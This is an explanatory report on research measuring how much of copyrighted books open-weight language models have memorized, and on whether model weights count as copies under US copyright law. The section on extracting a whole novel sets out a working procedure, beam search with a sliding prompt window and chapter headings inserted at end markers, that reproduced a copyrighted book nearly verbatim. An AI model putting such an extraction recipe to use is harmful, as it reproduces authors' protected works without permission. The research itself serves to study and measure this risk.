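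Some books have no good match for comparison. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so a tester would have to compare the existing ones with recent mysteries or with English prose in general. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues accept such comparisons if the tester discloses how loose the match is.

They also reject the view that extraction is unreliable evidence in general. John Morris and colleagues, among others, argued in 2025 that models can complete some texts word for word without having trained on them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that such experiments treat a text as new even when the training data contained near-duplicates of it. They add that if one extraction method failed, that wouldn't discredit another that had proper controls.

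### How many attempts it takes

A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ may be far above the baseline for unseen prose, but nobody will ever see the model produce it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A passage at the 0.1% threshold has about a 63% chance of being extracted at least once in a thousand attempts, and about a 95% chance in 3,000. In general, if the probability p of extracting a passage in one attempt is small, it takes about 3/p attempts to reach a 95% chance of success. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, that is 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

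Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues set two conditions for calling a passage "extractably memorized". The passage must score above the threshold from a matched comparison, and a fixed procedure must be able to produce it within a realistic number of attempts, with a stated probability of success. The procedure can be repeated sampling or another decoding method that takes about as much computation.

As an illustration, they allowed 100,000 attempts per passage and required a 95% chance of at least one success, which means a probability of at least about 0.003% per attempt. By that standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable verbatim from Llama 3.1 70B. Allowing up to five token edits in each 50-token target raised the share to 18.7%. Since 68.5% of the book was above the memorization threshold, more than half of it was memorized by the matched comparison but could not practically be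 extracted verbatim by sampling.

That last figure depends on the method as well as the model. It applies when the tester prompts with the preceding 50 tokens and samples with k set to 40. A better prompt or decoding rule could make more of the book extractable. The limit of 100,000 attempts is also arbitrary, and a court that cared about how much effort extraction takes would have to choose its own.

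### The monkey at the typewriter

Some people argue that a language model can output a page of a novel without containing it. The model's output is partly random, they say, so if someone runs it often enough, it will produce the page by luck. They compare this to a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random, which will eventually type the works of Shakespeare even though the typewriter doesn't contain them.

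The possibility that a model could output a passage does not prove that the model memorized it, because plain sampling from the whole vocabulary gives almost any string of words some probability above zero. Testing for memorization requires comparing how many attempts it takes to produce the passage with how many it takes to produce similar text that the model has never seen.

A monkey typing at random on a typewriter with 100,000 keys, one for each token in a model's vocabulary, would have a one in 10²⁵⁰ chance of typing a given 50-token passage. A language model is far more likely to produce a given passage of ordinary prose, because it has learned English. Even so, the most predictable passages in the newer books from the census had probabilities of only 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A memorized passage at the 0.1% threshold is at least a billion billion times more probable than those, a difference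 that neither luck nor knowledge of English explains.

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues allowed that a model might produce a passage by chance if the passage's probability was very close to zero. The later experiments give a reason to count some of those passages as memorized. A probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is too low to help someone who wants to read the book, but it can be strong evidence of memorization if comparable new prose never gets above 10⁻²¹. Chance is still a reasonable objection when the match is short, because the baseline probability for new prose is then high, or when the test has no baseline.

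### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Evidence about extraction has become more valuable in court since the *Kadrey* judge found too little proof of market harm. *On Memorization* (Authors Alliance, 2026) describes attempts to show such harm through memorization, using an experiment from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) as its example.

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 some further training, known as fine-tuning, and then prompted them with summaries of passages from 81 books. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not part of the fine-tuning, with single verbatim runs of more than 460 words. They conclude that the weights store copies of the books, and suggest that such output could substitute for the originals.

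In September 2026, Cooper published a critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the paper in litigation. Cooper argues that the experiment can't support the headline percentages.

Cooper objects mainly that the matches are too short. The percentages count every word of a book that falls in a match of at least five words, pooled over a hundred outputs for each passage. Two writers can easily use the same five words in a row by chance, and adding up many such matches doesn't produce strong evidence of memorization. By Cooper's count, 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model had coverage of 20–51% even though no output matched its own passage for more than 20 words in a row. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, scored 38.9% on Sally Rooney's *Normal People*, but its longest such match was 18 words.

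Cooper also complains that the paper doesn't break the coverage down by length of match, so nobody can tell how much of it comes from short matches. The false-positive rate is therefore crucial, even though a short match isn't necessarily accidental.

The prompts can also cause false positives. Liu and colleagues made each summary from the passage they hoped to extract, so it could contain the passage's names, events and distinctive words in the right order. They discarded any overlap of five or more consecutive words between prompt and output, but Cooper replies that a model can still assemble a match from smaller pieces. In an invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a trip "down to the marsh", and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If the book contains the same eight words, the method counts them as memorized.

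The latest version of the paper includes an analysis that bears on this objection. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between summary and passage in four ways, across 73,170 combinations of passage and model. None of the measures correlated above 0.09 with the length of the longest verbatim match. That is decent evidence that the summaries don't explain the long matches. But Cooper's objection was to the short ones, and an analysis of only the longest match for each passage can't show where those came from.

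Cooper's remaining technical objection is the lack of a negative control, which here would mean running the whole test on books published after the models were trained. Liu and colleagues ran a different control, fine-tuning the models on synthetic stories instead of real books. The abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, says that this produced "near-zero extraction". But Cooper points out that GPT-4o scored 19.4% on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* by the same measure. If 19.4% is close to zero in the control, it can't also mean that a fifth of a book is memorized in the main experiment. The latest abstract no longer says "near-zero".

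In that version, Liu and colleagues also report how high the measure goes by chance. When they compared pairs of unrelated books, an average of 0.9% of one book's words counted as covered by the other. When they compared a book with the models' outputs for an unrelated book, the average was 11.1%. The averages in the main experiments were 35.2% for books by the same author as the fine-tuning data and 48.5% for books by other authors. They conclude that their scores reflect genuine memorization.

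The gap is too large for chance overlap between unrelated texts to explain most of the coverage. But the models wrote the control outputs from summaries of a different book, so this comparison doesn't test for leakage from the prompt. Summarizing and testing a new novel in the same way would check for both chance overlap and leakage.

Liu and colleagues take the three models' agreement on which parts of a book they reproduce as a sign that the models trained on much the same data. They may be right, but this evidence has the same weakness, because the models also received the same summaries, which could have led them to the same short phrases.

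The longest matches are much harder to explain without memorization. Cooper accepts that a model could hardly produce a 200-word verbatim run by rearranging a summary, and the longest run in the paper is more than twice that length. So the experiment is good evidence that the models had memorized some passages, but it doesn't reliably measure how much of each book they had memorized.

Cooper also disputes that the outputs could replace the books. Cooper estimates that the experiment required generating more than 24,000 books' worth of text, and that the GPT-4o part alone cost at least $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. The output was a set of fragments mixed with other text and possibly out of order. Anyone who wanted to read one of the books this way would need a copy of it to write the summaries, and again to work out which fragments were genuine and where they belonged.

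## How much of which books the tested models had memorized

A study by Cooper and colleagues, first posted in May 2025 and revised for the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, is a more reliable guide to how much of a book a model has memorized. They measured extraction probabilities for 14 open-weight models throughout 200 books. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, as far as the test could detect, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few of them almost completely.

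### The books, the models and the test

All 200 books come from Books3. Cooper and colleagues drew 100 of them at random and picked the other 100 themselves. They started with *The Great Gatsby* and books by the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey*, then added popular novels, some academic books they liked, and a few works in the public domain, such as *Ulysses*. Once they noticed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some very popular books, they added more bestsellers. Choosing books this way helps find extreme cases, but it makes the sample, which is only about 0.1% of Books3, unrepresentative of the whole.

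The models date from 2023 and 2024. The number before the "B" in a model's name gives its size, so Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights. Developers trained ten of the models on Books3: nine versions of Llama, and Pythia 12B from the research group EleutherAI. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the training data for DeepSeek v1 67B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Google's Gemma 2 27B included Books3. Phi 4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, served as a control because its developers say they didn't train it on whole copyrighted books.

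Cooper and colleagues used their usual 50-token prompts and targets and the 0.1% threshold. They didn't know where the developers' software had cut the books during training, so they began a new passage every 10 characters. *The Great Gatsby*, which has 270,870 characters in Books3, gave them about 27,000 overlapping passages. Starting one at every character would have found slightly more memorized text but taken ten times as much computation.

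They then calculated the extraction coverage of each book at a threshold τ:

coverage(τ) = characters in at least one target with probability τ or higher ÷ all characters in the book

This measure counts a character as covered if any target containing it succeeds. Most characters lie in 15 to 20 different targets, since a 50-token target is usually 150 to 200 characters long. That makes high coverage easier to reach, though the exact match required for each target makes it harder. High coverage doesn't mean that the model will produce the whole book in one continuous passage, since the tester supplies the preceding 50 tokens of the real text every time.

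The controls suggest that 0.1% is a cautious threshold. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the only targets that reached it on Phi 4 were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama models on four books that came out in 2025, after the models' training. In one of these, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no target had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotes. Phi 4 is a poor control for older books because its developers may have trained it on works in the public domain. Its coverage of *The Great Gatsby* was 8.7%.

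The project involved more than 3,000 experiments and took 394 GPU days, or more than three months on a machine with four A100 processors. At that rate, testing all of Books3 on the same 14 models would take about a thousand GPU years.

### The average and the individual book

AI companies have called memorization a rare "bug", and the averages seem to support them. Cooper and colleagues drew three different random samples of 4,000 books from Books3 and took ten passages from each book. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest extraction rate of the 13 models in this experiment, at about 0.6%.

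An average of 0.6% could come from a line or two of every book, or from most of a few books and almost nothing of the rest. The collection is so large that 0.6% of it is, very roughly, the text of 1,200 books.

Coverage varied greatly from book to book. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was about 96.3% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49.1% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, one of the 100 random books. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey*, coverage was below 0.4% on every model at thresholds of 1% and above. The table compares that novel with the Harry Potter book on three models trained on both.

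| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

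The very low figures may come entirely from stock text, such as copyright notices, rather than the author's writing. Models often memorize these notices because publishers print nearly the same one in many books. Coverage of Tom Piazza's *Why New Orleans Matters* was between 1.2% and 1.5% on all 14 models, including Phi 4, and such uniform results probably come from stock text.

Fame partly explains which books a model memorizes, since popular books are more likely to appear in the training data several times, in whole or in quotation. But Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was 79.8% for *The Fellowship of the Ring* and only 5.7% for *Twilight* and 1.2% for *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, which were also enormous bestsellers. Coverage can also differ widely between books by the same author. It was 14.3% for Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and 0.9% for his novel *The Water Dancer*.

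These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* was 10.1% in this study, but 68.5% in the later census, which set a much lower threshold.

### Differences between models

The next table gives coverage at the 0.1% threshold for eight of the books on six of the models.

| Book | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek v1 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
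|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 12.5% | 73.6% | 71.8% | 88.8% | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 2.3% | 19.2% | 17.9% | 79.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.6% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 76.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 0.6% | 7.8% | 15.0% | 72.7% | 4.4% | 33.9% |
| *Things Fall Apart* | 1.1% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 32.0% | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 10.1% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
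| *Twilight* | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Goldfinch* | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

How much a model had memorized depended heavily on its size. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized far more of nearly every book in the table than Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model of the same generation.

Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of similar size. Coverage of *Ulysses* rose from 1.6% on Llama 1 65B to 76.1% on Llama 3.1 70B, although Meta had trained both models on Books3. But Llama 2 70B had slightly lower coverage of *The Great Gatsby* and *The Fellowship of the Ring* than Llama 1 65B.

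Cooper and colleagues say that the Llama models memorized more than other companies' models of similar size, but their table contains exceptions. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B's coverage of *The Old Man and the Sea* was 33.9%, more than twice Llama 2 70B's.

Differences in training data may explain some of the variation between companies, but Cooper and colleagues think that other training choices matter too. They found strong evidence that several companies had trained on the whole first Harry Potter book, yet the resulting models memorized very different amounts of it. Whether a developer removes duplicates from the training data, for example, affects how much a model memorizes.

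Extracting a passage from a model doesn't show which training source it came from. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet. A company could have trained a model on those web pages without using the novel.

All 14 models are at least about two years old, so their results may not apply to the models people use in late 2026. The Llama results suggest that a newer or larger model may memorize more, but a developer could reverse that by removing duplicates from the training data more carefully. A plaintiff would need to test the model in dispute.

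### Longer prompts

Prompting a model with more of the preceding text often extracts passages that a 50-token prompt doesn't. Cooper and colleagues tried prompts of 25 to 800 tokens on several books, each with a 50-token target. On Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token ones.

The longer prompts must mostly have drawn out text from *Beloved* that the model had already memorized, rather than making the next words easy to guess. Coverage of *Great Big Beautiful Life* stayed at zero at every prompt length, apart from the copyright notice. Even 800 tokens of a novel don't normally let a model guess the next 50 exactly.

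Coverage of *Beloved* and Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* began to level off as the prompts got longer, and some long stretches of Coates's book never reached the threshold.

The result for *Beloved* is therefore strong evidence of memorization, but it doesn't show that the novel is easy to extract. The tester has to supply roughly 600 words of the book to get fewer than 40 back. Testing the model with a short prompt or a simple request would better show how much effort extraction takes.

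### A whole novel from one prompt

Cooper and colleagues chose *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* for an attempt to extract a whole book, because the probabilities on Llama 3.1 70B were high throughout it. They wrote about 100 lines of fairly standard code, which worked as follows:

1. The program gave the model a six-token prompt from the novel's first line, "Mr. and Mrs. D".
2. The model generated 50 tokens with beam search, keeping eight candidate continuations at each step.
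3. The program added those 50 tokens to the prompt, and the model generated 50 more.
4. When the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program began deleting the oldest 50 each time it added a new 50.

The program soon deleted the original six tokens from the prompt. From then on, the model was continuing its own output, without any text that the researchers had copied from the novel's prose.

Llama needed help only at the ends of chapters, where it tended to output a marker that ends the text. The program replaced this marker with a heading such as "CHAPTER THREE", and the model continued the story. A chapter number reveals almost nothing about the chapter's content, so this help doesn't weaken the evidence of memorization.

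The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. Cooper and colleagues removed some differences in the formatting of italics and ellipses, then compared the two texts word by word and got a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the remaining differences were trivial. For example, the model produced "Mom" where the British edition in Books3 has "Mum", and it occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

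They got this result after trying only a few settings and short prompts. A user would still need some technical skill and hardware that can run a model with 70 billion weights, but wouldn't need a copy of the novel.

Lemley and Cooper report that the same code also generated hundreds of pages of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* nearly verbatim when they gave it only the first sentence. When they tried prompts of various lengths from the opening of *Sandman Slim*, the model soon stopped reproducing the novel each time and generated new text instead.

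The invented version included the names James Stark and Sandman Slim, which weren't in the prompt. So the model had learned who the main character was, perhaps from the novel or from reviews of it, but the experiment showed no sign that it had memorized the prose.

Cooper and colleagues call the Harry Potter result an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested. But the result disproves the general claim that a language model can't reproduce a whole book from its weights. Lemley and Cooper also cite work by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, who extracted large near-verbatim portions of books from commercial AI products.

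### The claim of 95%

Lemley and Cooper describe these results more strongly than the study's figures support. They say that for highly memorized books such as *Harry Potter* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Llama 3.1 70B's extraction probabilities are "over 95% in all locations". They specify in a footnote that this refers to 50-token prompts and 50-token targets.

The study used those same lengths and found that targets with a probability of 50% or more covered only 43.26% of the Harry Potter book. Coverage can't increase when the threshold rises, so at a threshold of 95% it is at most 43.26%. The file also contains the first chapter of the sequel, but one chapter can't account for all the uncovered text, which is more than half of the total. For *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, even targets with a probability of 25% or more covered only 54.39% of the file.

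The claim is therefore wrong if it means that nearly every passage has a probability above 95%. It might be true if it means only that every part of the book contains some such passages, and the footnote adds that such probabilities "exist throughout these works". Lemley and Cooper may also have had longer prompts in mind, since probabilities in the study approach or reach 100% when the prompt is longer. Or they may have confused probability with coverage, which was 96.3% for *Harry Potter* at the 0.1% threshold. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

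The difference matters if a court asks how much effort extraction takes. But it doesn't undermine Lemley and Cooper's main example, because that example relies on the one-prompt experiment, which produced the book.

Beam search could recover the whole novel even though more than half of it fell short of 50% in the main test. One reason is that beam search can find memorized text with a probability below 50%, as long as competing continuations are less likely. Another is that the model usually had up to 3,000 tokens of context during beam search, instead of 50. The main test also accepted only exact matches to a British text, while the model tended to produce American spelling, so a target containing "Mum" could get a low score even if the model had memorized the rest of the passage perfectly.

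### What exact matching misses

In March 2026, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, proposed a way to count such near misses. They set a limit on the number of edits, for example five tokens in a 50-token target, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The near-verbatim extraction probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts within that limit:

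p(near-verbatim) = Σ P(v | prompt), for every text v within the allowed number of edits of the target

In one of Lemley and Cooper's examples, Llama 1 13B generates the exact text of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with a probability of 14.31%. It generates two slightly different versions with probabilities of 14.77% and 6.71%, so the chance of getting one of the three is 35.79%. Greedy decoding returns one of the altered versions, so the basic yes-or-no test would record a failure.

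Adding up every acceptable version directly is impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token target, and insertions and deletions add even more. Running the model many times and counting the near matches would work, but a reliable estimate for a passage at the 0.1% threshold takes about 100,000 runs.

Cooper and colleagues use a modified beam search instead. At each step, it considers only the 40 most probable next tokens after each partial text and keeps about 20 of the most probable texts so far. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished texts that are close enough to the target. The search may miss some acceptable versions, so the true probability is at least this total. The search takes about as much computation as running the model 20 times.

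On Wikipedia text, this method found that 2.57% of passages were extractable from OLMo 2 32B, compared with 1.42% when only exact matches counted. Exact matching therefore missed about 45% of the passages that the new method found. The share missed may differ for novels and for other models, and it was about a third for *The Da Vinci Code* in the later census.

For some passages, the probability of an exact match was zero but the near-verbatim probability was over 85%. This can happen if a single token of the original is not among the 40 that top-k sampling allows. The model may still reproduce the rest of the passage almost every time, and a change of one word would rarely matter in a copyright case.

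## What the US Copyright Act means by a fixed copy

A model that can recite most of a novel has memorized it, but a court would still have to decide whether the model's weights are a "copy" under a few lines of the Copyright Act of 1976.

### The wording and its contradiction

Section 106 of the Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive right "to reproduce the copyrighted work in copies". Section 101 defines copies as "material objects, other than phonorecords, in which a work ..." (*Copyright Law of the United States*, the Copyright Office's edition of the Act). Phonorecords are objects that hold sound recordings, such as CDs. A work can be fixed by any method, including one invented after 1976, but people must be able to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work from the object, with a machine if necessary.

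This definition relies on the word "fixed", which the same section also defines. In the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, a work is fixed when its embodiment is made "by or under the authority of the author" and is "sufficiently permanent or stable" for people to perceive, reproduce or communicate the work "for a period of more than transitory duration".

Lemley and Cooper point out that these provisions contradict each other. Read literally, they make a printed book a copy of a novel only if the novel is fixed in it, and the novel is fixed in it only if the author made or authorized the printing. A book that a pirate prints without permission therefore isn't a copy, and the pirate hasn't infringed. On this reading, the Act recognizes only authorized copies, which presumably don't infringe.

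The trouble is that the Act uses the same definitions to decide both whether a work is fixed, which federal copyright protection requires, and whether someone has made a copy that may infringe. The phrase about the author's authority is absurd when applied to infringement, but it makes sense for protection. If a stranger secretly records an improvised speech, for example, that recording shouldn't decide whether the speaker has a federal copyright.

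Lemley and Cooper say that earlier scholarship hardly discussed the contradiction, apart from footnotes by two law professors, Anthony Reese in 2001 and Tyler Ochoa in 2004. Courts have either ignored it or never noticed it. It is easy to miss because lawyers often omit the words that create it when they quote the definition of "fixed". In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit replaced the reference to the author's authority with an ellipsis. The U.S. Copyright Office did the same in its May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training*.

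Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges can't decide what a copy is from the plain meaning of the Act's words, because those words are incoherent, and may have to turn to policy, logic and the purpose of the law. They don't expect a court to rule that nothing infringes.

Courts more or less ignore the words "by or under the authority of the author" and apply the rest of the definition literally. Lemley and Cooper call the problem with those words tangential to AI models. The greater difficulty is that people must be able to reproduce a work from the object, but the definition doesn't specify how dependably. Lemley and Cooper write that a work could be fixed in a model's weights if someone can "reliably" perceive or reproduce it from them. The word "reliably" isn't in the Act, and although it is a reasonable interpretation of "stable", a court could read the definition without it.

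### Object, reproduction and duration

Apart from the phrase about the author's authority, the Act's definitions set three requirements for a fixed copy: there must be a material object, someone must be able to reproduce the work from it, and the work must remain in it for more than a transitory duration.

A model meets the first requirement, that a copy be a material object, because its weights are stored on a disk or in a memory chip and courts have long accepted computers as material objects. Lemley and Cooper add that the computer must actually store the work, not merely have the potential to generate it.

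An object can meet the second requirement without looking like the work. A disk that holds an e-book is a copy even though nobody can read its pattern of 1s and 0s by eye, because a machine can turn the pattern back into text. Nobody has to look at the text either. The definition lists "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated" as alternatives, so it is enough that someone could reproduce the work.

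In 1980, Congress added a definition of a computer program to the Act, describing it as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses to bring about a certain result. Weights that generate a novel seem to fit this definition, but Lemley and Cooper don't think it helps much, since the Act never connects it to what copyright protects or what infringes copyright.

The federal appeals courts have disagreed about the third requirement, duration. A House of Representatives report on the 1976 Act excluded works "captured momentarily in the 'memory' of a computer" from fixation. A film frame on a cinema screen isn't a fixed copy either, although it lasts long enough for the audience to see it.

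In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that a program loaded into a computer's working memory was a fixed copy because it stayed there long enough for a technician to view it and diagnose faults. Lemley and Cooper say the court ignored the legislative history.

The Second Circuit reached a different result in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). It held that a cable company didn't fix television programmes by passing them through a buffer that held one small piece at a time for no more than 1.2 seconds. Lemley and Cooper cite the Fourth Circuit's *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004) for the same rule, that a few seconds of buffering don't make a fixed copy, even though a person could perceive the work in that time.

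Lemley and Cooper treat the later cases as a departure from *MAI*, but the results may be compatible. A program can stay in a computer's working memory for hours if the machine stays on. A court could find that this is more than a transitory duration and still find that 1.2 seconds is too short.

For a file of weights, none of this is close. The file can last for years. Duration becomes an issue only if someone argues that the novel isn't in the file at all and exists for the first time while the model is generating it. (Lemley and Cooper also see the buffering cases as a possible basis for exempting models, but say that this would extend the law.)

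### The Copyright Office's view

The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, argues in its 2025 report that a model's weights are fixed because they are lists of numbers that don't change unless someone trains the model further. It also argues that people can, with the aid of a machine, perceive or reproduce the works a model has memorized, because software can generate and display them. The Office concludes there is a "strong argument" that copying the weights of such a model reproduces the memorized works.

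Lemley and Cooper summarize this as a declaration, "without case support", that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy because the weights themselves are fixed. The Office's report makes a narrower claim, which applies only where a model can generate a verbatim or substantially similar version of a training example without the prompt supplying the expression. The Office also says that the question depends on whether the model has retained "substantial protectable expression" from the particular work. The report does cite a ruling in *Andersen* that let a claim about the contents of a trained model go forward, but the court decided only whether the plaintiffs had alleged enough.

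The Copyright Office relies partly on Cooper and Grimmelmann, who wrote in 2024 that a model that has memorized training data is a "copy" of those data under copyright law. Cooper, who now joins Lemley in arguing for a narrower rule, had earlier endorsed something close to the Office's view.

The Office's first step shows that the model's numbers are fixed if they don't change, but it doesn't follow that a novel is fixed in them. The second step has to establish that, and there the Office treats reproduction as something that either can or can't happen. Suppose a model produces one passage on every run and another on one run in a thousand. The weights are equally permanent in both cases, and someone can extract either passage, so the Office's reasoning gives the same answer for both. Lemley and Cooper think the difference in frequency matters.

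Lemley and Cooper approach the question of what counts as a fixed copy by looking at older technologies. Their examples range from a computer retrieving a work it already stores to a computer making something new on the spot, in which case the person who asked for the work fixes it. In each example, it helps to ask what the object stores, what varies from one use to the next, and who or what supplies the information that isn't stored.

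### Files that return the same work

A compressed music or image file is the easiest example, even if the compression is lossy. The U.S. Copyright Office describes how JPEG represents a picture as a series of cosine waves of different frequencies and stores a numerical coefficient for each. The numbers look nothing like the picture, and the decoded picture differs slightly from the original.

Lemley and Cooper would still call a photo file that has lost some detail a copy, or at least a partial one. The file produces the same slightly worse picture every time, and nobody fills in the missing detail.

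A file can be a copy even if it is inaccurate and people can't read it. A JPEG also consists of numbers, so anyone who argues that a model can't contain a novel because its weights are "just numbers" has to explain how the two differ.

Programmers write source code in a language people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into object code, the 1s and 0s that run the machine. The two versions look nothing alike, but a given compiler translates the same source code predictably, and the resulting program reliably does what the source code specifies. The stored object code is complete, so the user doesn't have to supply any part of the program.

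Lemley and Cooper compare training a model to translating a text. A translator makes many choices that no rule dictates, so two translators will produce different texts. But once a translation is finished, it stays the same for every reader. Fixation depends on whether the result is stable, even if the process that created it was unpredictable. Training is also unpredictable, but the finished weights are stable, and the variation arises later, when someone runs the model.

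According to Lemley and Cooper, people who discussed fixation in computers under the 1976 Act had deterministic reproduction in mind. Their evidence is the 1978 report of a national commission on new technology and copyright. The commission thought that whatever a computer produced would come from its database, its program and the choices of a human user, and it dismissed the idea of a computer creating new content as too speculative. The law professor Pamela Samuelson wrote in 1986 that this view was already wrong in some cases. The report is good evidence of what experts expected at the time, but it came out two years after Congress passed the Act, so it is only indirect evidence of what Congress meant.

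### A garden that won't stay still

In 1984 the painter Chapman Kelley planted *Wildflower Works* in Grant Park, Chicago. It was two huge ellipses of native wildflowers, arranged to bloom in sequence so that the colours changed through the season and grew brighter towards the centre. Twenty years later the Chicago Park District cut the garden to less than half its size and turned the ellipses into rectangles. Kelley sued under a law that protects certain artworks from mutilation, but that law covers only works eligible for copyright.

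The Seventh Circuit held in 2011 that Kelley's garden was not fixed. The garden consisted of living plants, and almost everything about them changed. Some species spread and others died. Birds and the wind brought in new seeds, while rabbits and insects did damage. Kelley had chosen the initial arrangement, but natural forces determined most of what visitors saw at any given moment.

The judges treated stability and duration as separate questions. They accepted that people could perceive the plants for more than a transitory period. A garden lasts much longer than 1.2 seconds. But they called the barrier "not temporal but essential", because a garden's nature is to change. They also asked when the garden would have become fixed, whether at planting, at the first blossoms or in full bloom. A court would need to know this to compare the garden with an alleged imitation.

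The judges accepted that a written or drawn plan for a garden is a fixed copy of the design. They also distinguished Alexander Calder's mobiles from the garden, because a mobile looks different whenever the air moves it but the object itself is "obviously fixed and stable". A language model seems more like the mobile than the garden, since its weights stay the same while its output varies.

Lemley and Cooper think *Kelley* "goes too far". They argue that a garden's initial conditions and the gardener's care make its development mostly reproducible. They point out that people plan gardens with blueprints, which would be useless if the results weren't fairly predictable.

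This only partly answers the court. A plan that works twice is stable, but the judges had already accepted that, and stability doesn't establish which of the garden's many states is the work. Lemley and Cooper also describe the holding as if it rested on fixation alone. The judges also relied on lack of authorship, because they thought nature had determined most of the garden's appearance. Kelley therefore couldn't have won on fixation alone.

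The case was about whether Kelley had a copyright at all, not about copying. Lemley and Cooper presume that the same standard applies to infringing copies, since the same definition covers both. But the judges' practical worry largely disappears when a publisher sues over a novel, because a court can compare any output from the model with the stable printed text.

### Games in which the player changes the picture

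Courts had to deal with arcade games, which looked different every time someone played them. The Second Circuit's *Stern Electronics, Inc. v. Kaufman* (1982) concerned *Scramble*, in which a player flies a spaceship through six scenes, bombing fuel depots and avoiding missiles. After Stern began selling the game, a competitor, Omni, brought out a cheaper one with the same name that looked and sounded virtually identical.

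Omni argued that copyright could protect only the written program, because the images and sounds changed with each player's decisions and so weren't fixed. This would have left Stern with a weak right, since a determined competitor could write a new program that put the same game on the screen. As the judges explained, many different programs can produce the same result, just as a computer can display a "4" by adding 2 and 2 or by subtracting 3 from 7.

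The machine's memory chips held a program and data, not a recording of anyone's game, and the circuits used them to produce the images during play. The player controlled the ship's speed and altitude and when it bombed or fired, but the chips determined how the images could vary in response. The Third Circuit quoted this description with approval in *Williams Electronics v. Artic Intl*, a case about the game *Defender*.

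The court rejected Omni's argument because many of the sights and sounds, and their order, stayed the same in every game, and this repeated part was substantial enough to protect. In *Midway v. Artic*, a similar case that Lemley and Cooper cite, the Seventh Circuit said that a player can only choose among the limited number of sequences the game allows.

The court in *Stern* relied on the permanence of the program in the chips, although Lemley and Cooper describe it as finding fixation "on the screen display", where an image lasts only an instant. On that reading, *Stern* more strongly supports the view that a model can contain a novel, because the chips held instructions for producing the display and the court treated the display as fixed even though no complete sequence of images was stored anywhere.

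### Maps without pictures

Instructions were even more important in the Ninth Circuit's *Micro Star v. FormGen Inc.* (1998), a case about the shooting game *Duke Nukem 3D*. The game came with 29 levels and a tool that let players build more. FormGen, one of the companies behind the game, encouraged players to share their levels for free. Micro Star, a software distributor, downloaded 300 of them and sold them on a CD.

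The game had three parts. An art library held the pictures, and each level had a MAP file that listed which picture went where. A program called the game engine read the MAP file, fetched the pictures and drew the scene. If a MAP file called for scuba gear at the bottom of the screen, the engine found that image in the library and put it there.

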